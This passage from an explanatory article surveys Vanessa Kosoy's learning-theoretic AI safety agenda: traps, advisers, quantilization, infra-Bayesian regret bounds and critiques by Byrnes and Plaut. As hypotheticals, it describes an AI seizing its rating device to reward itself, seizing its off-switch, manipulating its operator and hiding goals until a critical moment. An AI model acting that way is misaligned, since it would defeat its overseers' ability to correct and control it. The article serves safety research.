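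Under this rule, shutting an AI down can be a loss or a gain. Suppose people would achieve 0.8 per step without the AI. Shutting it down loses 0.1 per step if the AI would raise this to 0.9, but gains 0.5 if the AI would lower it to 0.3. The AI cannot learn from experience which it would be, because once it is destroyed it can no longer use the information. Kosoy therefore proposes giving the AI an adviser. She would also have an AI suggest changes to its own code, explain them in ordinary language, and let the adviser decide whether to make them.

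Corrupting a reward signal can also be an irreversible mistake. Suppose a person rates an AI's work at every step, and the AI seizes the rating device and gives itself a 1 forever. This move earns the highest possible ratings, even though every later step may be worth 0 by the person's values. Further experience would not correct the AI, because it would keep receiving the highest rating. Kosoy treats corruption as a special case of a trap, assuming that the AI is meant to achieve its goals without entering corrupt states. Under that assumption, an adviser who never tampers with the device protects the AI from this trap as from any other.

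Advice can also show the AI what people want, but people's actions reveal their preferences imperfectly. In Kosoy's example, someone declines to bet $100 on beating Garry Kasparov at chess. An AI that could win the game cannot tell whether the person expects to lose, dislikes chess or does not want the money.

Her proposed remedy, *learning by teaching*, uses the fact that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have found. An adviser makes suggestions to an operator, who acts on them. The AI can watch or take the place of either one. When it advises, it can try several guesses about the task and see which ones the operator accepts. Some advice could manipulate the operator irreversibly, so the AI first has to learn from the adviser which kinds of advice are safe.

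### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Real advisers sometimes make fatal mistakes. In 2021 Kosoy proposed a standard that allows for this, the *Hippocratic principle*. It requires that an AI not make the expected outcome, according to the user's own beliefs, worse than if the user had worked alone. An AI can meet this standard in any environment, even one with traps, by leaving everything to the user, but meeting it while being useful is difficult.

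Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explains Kosoy's algorithm for this in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The AI and the user share a keyboard. The user regularly reports how likely the project is to succeed or fail over various periods without further help. The AI learns to predict both what the user would do next and how the user would later judge the result. It can then take over for an hour as follows:

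1. It draws, say, five courses of action from its model of what the user might do.
2. It picks the one that it expects to leave the user most optimistic.
3. It carries this out only if it can show that the user's chance of success is higher than with the user in control.

Choosing from a sample of baseline behaviour is a form of *quantilization*, and it enforces the limit described earlier on departures from a baseline. If the user has a 1 per cent chance of ruining the project in that hour, the chance that at least one of the five samples is ruinous is 4.9 per cent. As long as the AI's model of the user is accurate, its risk is no higher than this, even if it always mistakes a ruinous plan for the best one. If the user alone would have a 50 per cent chance of success, taking over is certain to be worthwhile only if the chance of success, given that the hour does not end in ruin, is at least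 52.6 per cent.

The risk adds up when the AI takes over repeatedly. Over 100 such hours, the user alone would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding ruin, while an AI that ran the full 4.9 per cent risk each time would have less than a 1 per cent chance. One commenter on the review warned that repeated quantilizing can produce an agent that pursues its own ends through actions that each look human. They added that Kosoy's scheme avoids this by returning to the user's estimates of success, which, as noted earlier, have to be well calibrated.

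The principle does not guarantee vanishing regret, because an AI can satisfy it by pressing the button its user believes is right, even if the user is wrong.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In the delegation theorems, the learner starts with a list of complete environments, one of which is the true one. An AI in the real world cannot have such a list, because the world contains the AI's own computer, people and other machines, and is too complex for the AI to simulate. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world.

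Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent judges a policy by its expected reward in the worst of them. Byrnes repeats an example of Kosoy's in which the world is an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. The set contains every probability distribution with that property, whatever probabilities it assigns to the even-numbered bits.

This could also justify simple models of a complicated world. Kosoy suggests dividing the world's states into a finite number of cells and letting an imaginary opponent choose the exact state within each cell. The agent no longer needs a true model of everything, but a coarse division makes it very cautious. If edible and deadly mushrooms that look alike fall into the same cell, the agent assumes the worst and never eats either kind.

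To see whether the approach removes the problem of traps, we can apply its definition of learning. Let V(π, μ, γ) be the value of policy π in environment μ, on the scale from 0 to 1. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy π_γ for each discount factor, chosen without knowing the true hypothesis, such that for every hypothesis Φ in the class

[max over π of min over μ in Φ of V(π, μ, γ)] − [min over μ in Φ of V(π_γ, μ, γ)] → 0 as γ → 1

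The first bracket is the best guarantee available to someone who knows that Φ is true, and the second is the learner's guarantee under Φ.

In the two-button problem, learnability depends on whether we put the two environments in separate hypotheses or the same one. If they are separate, each hypothesis contains only one environment, which is also its worst case, so the definition reduces to the ordinary one and the class is still unlearnable.

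If a single hypothesis contains both environments, even someone who knows the hypothesis is true cannot tell which button is good. The best they can guarantee is 1/2, by tossing a fair coin. A learner can do the same, so the class is learnable.

| Hypotheses in the class | Best guarantee if told the hypothesis | Lowest worst-case regret | Chance of ruin with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| {μ_A} and {μ_B} | 1 under each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
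| {μ_A, μ_B} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| {μ_A}, {μ_B} and {μ_A, μ_B} | 1, 1 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Infra-Bayesianism therefore does not remove the problem. Merging the two environments lowers the standard to what an ignorant learner can achieve, just as putting a fair coin inside a single environment did, but it doesn't make ruin less likely. If a safe action is worth 0.9 per step, waiting forever is optimal under the merged hypothesis. This may be sensible, but the learner never finds out which button is good.

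*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is consistent with this, since it lists traps and incomplete hypotheses as separate problems. It presents infra-Bayesianism as a response to incomplete hypotheses.

### What the 2023 report proposes for traps

The report identifies two difficulties with traps. Nobody can efficiently compute good plans in general, and it is unclear what learning should mean. The report suggests two research directions besides the expanding safety envelope described earlier.

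One is to look for algorithms that provably come close to the Bayes-optimal policy. Kosoy suggests measuring a policy's success by how much of the possible improvement over a simple baseline it achieves:

(reward of the policy − reward of the baseline) / (Bayes-optimal reward − reward of the baseline)

In the earlier problem with 50 switches, suppose turning every switch on earns 0.5 on average and the best combination earns 1. An efficient algorithm can guarantee 7/8, which gives a ratio of 0.75. For many other hard problems, researchers have conjectured the best ratio any efficient algorithm can reach, and Kosoy thinks a similar result is conceivable for planning with traps.

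The other direction is a *metacognitive agent*, which can act in the world, run programs and observe their output. If running most programs does no lasting harm, the agent can experiment with them freely, as a learner does with the arms of a bandit. It can then use what it learns to plan better in the outside world, where mistakes may be permanent. This addresses the computational difficulty of planning, but not the ignorance behind the two-button proof, which holds however much the learner can compute.

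### Infra-Bayesian regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

Theorists have since proved regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners, mostly in problems where a bad choice affects only one round. Kosoy began with bandits in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and left reinforcement learning for later work. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy studied a more general problem, in which each hypothesis assigns a set of possible outcome distributions to every decision.

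The learner of Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, is also efficient to compute. An adversary first fixes the true hypothesis, which gives each arm a set of allowed outcome distributions. In each round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees the outcome. Regret is

T · V* − expected total reward

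where V* is the highest worst-case reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. When linear equations on the average outcome define the sets, together with a technical condition, regret grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

These bandits have no states, and an arm's set of distributions is the same in every round, so no pull can lower the guarantee V*. The adversary can still lower rewards in response to the learner's past pulls. Suppose there are two arms, each with an average reward that can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. The adversary could set both averages to 1 until the learner first pulls the second arm, and to 0.6 from then on. An early pull would permanently reduce the learner's average reward by 0.4 per round, but V* is 0.6, so the learner has no regret. This definition of regret does not count permanent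 losses that the true hypothesis allows.

The way these learners explore would be dangerous if an arm could do permanent harm. Kosoy and Pathak first present a simpler algorithm, which plays its chosen arm for a block of T^(2/3) rounds (10,000 rounds when T is one million). If its current estimates allow no possible outcome for some arm, it plays that arm to learn about it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner, an agent for problems without states. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learners in an environment where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities. Neither this experiment nor the bandit bounds show how an agent could avoid an unknown trap in a single run without resets.

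### Is the indirect argument too easy?

Byrnes's main doubt is about how a regret bound would imply safety. Many researchers worry that an advanced AI might seize control of its own off-switch. In Kosoy's approach, one would prove that the AI scores well by human values, note that seizing the switch would score badly, and conclude that the AI will not do it. Byrnes found no specific flaw in this argument, but thought it seemed too easy and that the hard part must be hidden somewhere.

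Kosoy compared the argument to cryptography. If a certain function is hard to invert, a proof can show that a protocol is safe from every attack without listing the attacks. Such proofs are hard to produce and rest on unproved assumptions, but people can examine those assumptions.

The two-button proof supports both Byrnes and Kosoy. Suppose seizing the switch is irreversible and good in some environments in the class, irreversible and bad in others, and the learner has no safe way to tell which kind it is in. Then no regret bound can hold over the whole class without outside help. Any bound that implies safety must rely on an adviser or a narrower class, and the difficulty Byrnes suspected lies there. Kosoy is right that stating this as an explicit assumption is progress, because others can then check whether it holds.

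Byrnes also doubts that an AI can become very capable just by updating the probabilities it gives to hypotheses. To invent new concepts, it would have to try out lines of thought, set itself subgoals and learn which thoughts are productive. Byrnes thinks an AI that learns this way might by default seize control of its off-switch to keep learning. Kosoy agreed that capable agents need to learn in this way, and said she was trying to formalise it with what she now calls metacognitive agents. But her approach assumes running most programs does no irreversible harm. If Byrnes is right, thinking can itself lead into a trap, and the assumption fails for the most important programs.

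Kosoy has two partial answers. She suggests running the AI in encrypted form so that the computation can affect the world only through its official output, though this would make the AI far slower. She also expects hidden goals to appear as malign hypotheses, which predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then make a harmful action look best. A learner that delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what is safe would ask the adviser at that moment. This works only if the learner still considers the true hypothesis, which it may already have dropped if the malign one has become overwhelmingly more probable.

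Plaut makes a similar recommendation, based on the observation that AI systems often fail in situations unlike their training. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in the way. Its training is equally compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot cannot work out which is true by generalising, however cleverly. Plaut doubts that training can cover every situation or that people can supervise every action, and therefore wants the robot to recognise its uncertainty and ask.

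Plaut accepts the objection that a misaligned AI would not ask for help honestly, and presents the method as part of training an aligned system rather than as a way to catch a misaligned one. The designer would make the AI uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask. This claim is narrower than the one Kosoy hopes to prove, but it does not require a theory of all intelligent agents.

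### Bounds against the wrong reward

A regret bound protects people only if the reward it uses is close to what they value. If the reward in the theorem is always within δ of what people value, the AI's true regret per step exceeds the proved bound by at most 2δ. With a bound of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, true regret per step is at most 0.03. But if the reward is badly wrong in even one inescapable state, such as one where the AI controls the rating device, the AI can spend nearly the whole horizon there. The designers may then be unable to correct their error, so deploying an AI with a chosen reward can itself be irreversible.

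Kosoy replies that the theorem should measure regret by people's actual values, even if the AI cannot observe them directly. Her 2017 learner did this but needed a much better adviser. Values that depend on distant events are even harder to handle. Suppose an AI chooses each day between two health programmes, only one of which prevents malaria, and never learns the results. There is no trap because it can switch every day, yet its worst-case regret over T days is at least T/2. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that ruling out traps is not enough when rewards are hidden.

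### Idealised theorems and today's AI systems

The classes that existing theorems cover are also far simpler than the real world. A world of 100 objects with ten possible states each has 10¹⁰⁰ states, so bounds that grow with the number of states are useless. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites Kosoy's work and calls for guarantees that apply to agents running on the largest current hardware, not just to theoretical stand-ins. It also notes that a bound on average regret still permits single errors, which may be unacceptable when one error could cause large-scale harm.

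Kosoy defends simple models as a first step. She starts with assumptions that make a problem solvable but keep part of its core difficulty, then weakens them. Each of her delegation schemes has required less of the adviser than the one before, and the 2021 scheme allows the user to enter a trap occasionally. There has been less progress in extending the theory to larger environments. Kosoy and Pathak write that known results in learning theory are probably insufficient to solve alignment.

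Another objection is that nobody designs today's AI systems to satisfy these theorems. Kosoy replied to Byrnes that regret bounds are a standard for judging algorithms, not a description of how they work. She believes any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior, although nobody yet knows which prior or how quickly the regret vanishes. Even if she is right, the prior cannot give weight to both two-button environments, because no algorithm has vanishing regret under a prior that does. Her claim therefore does not show that these algorithms can avoid unknown traps.

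Plaut makes a more modest case for the theorems as "conceptual signposts" for practical research. For example, they give researchers a reason to check whether an AI system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained for conversation were poorly calibrated, so answers they gave a 90 per cent probability, for example, were not right 90 per cent of the time. But correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models. These probabilities could help a model decide when to ask for help, but a multiple-choice test does not show that it would ask before taking an irreversible action.
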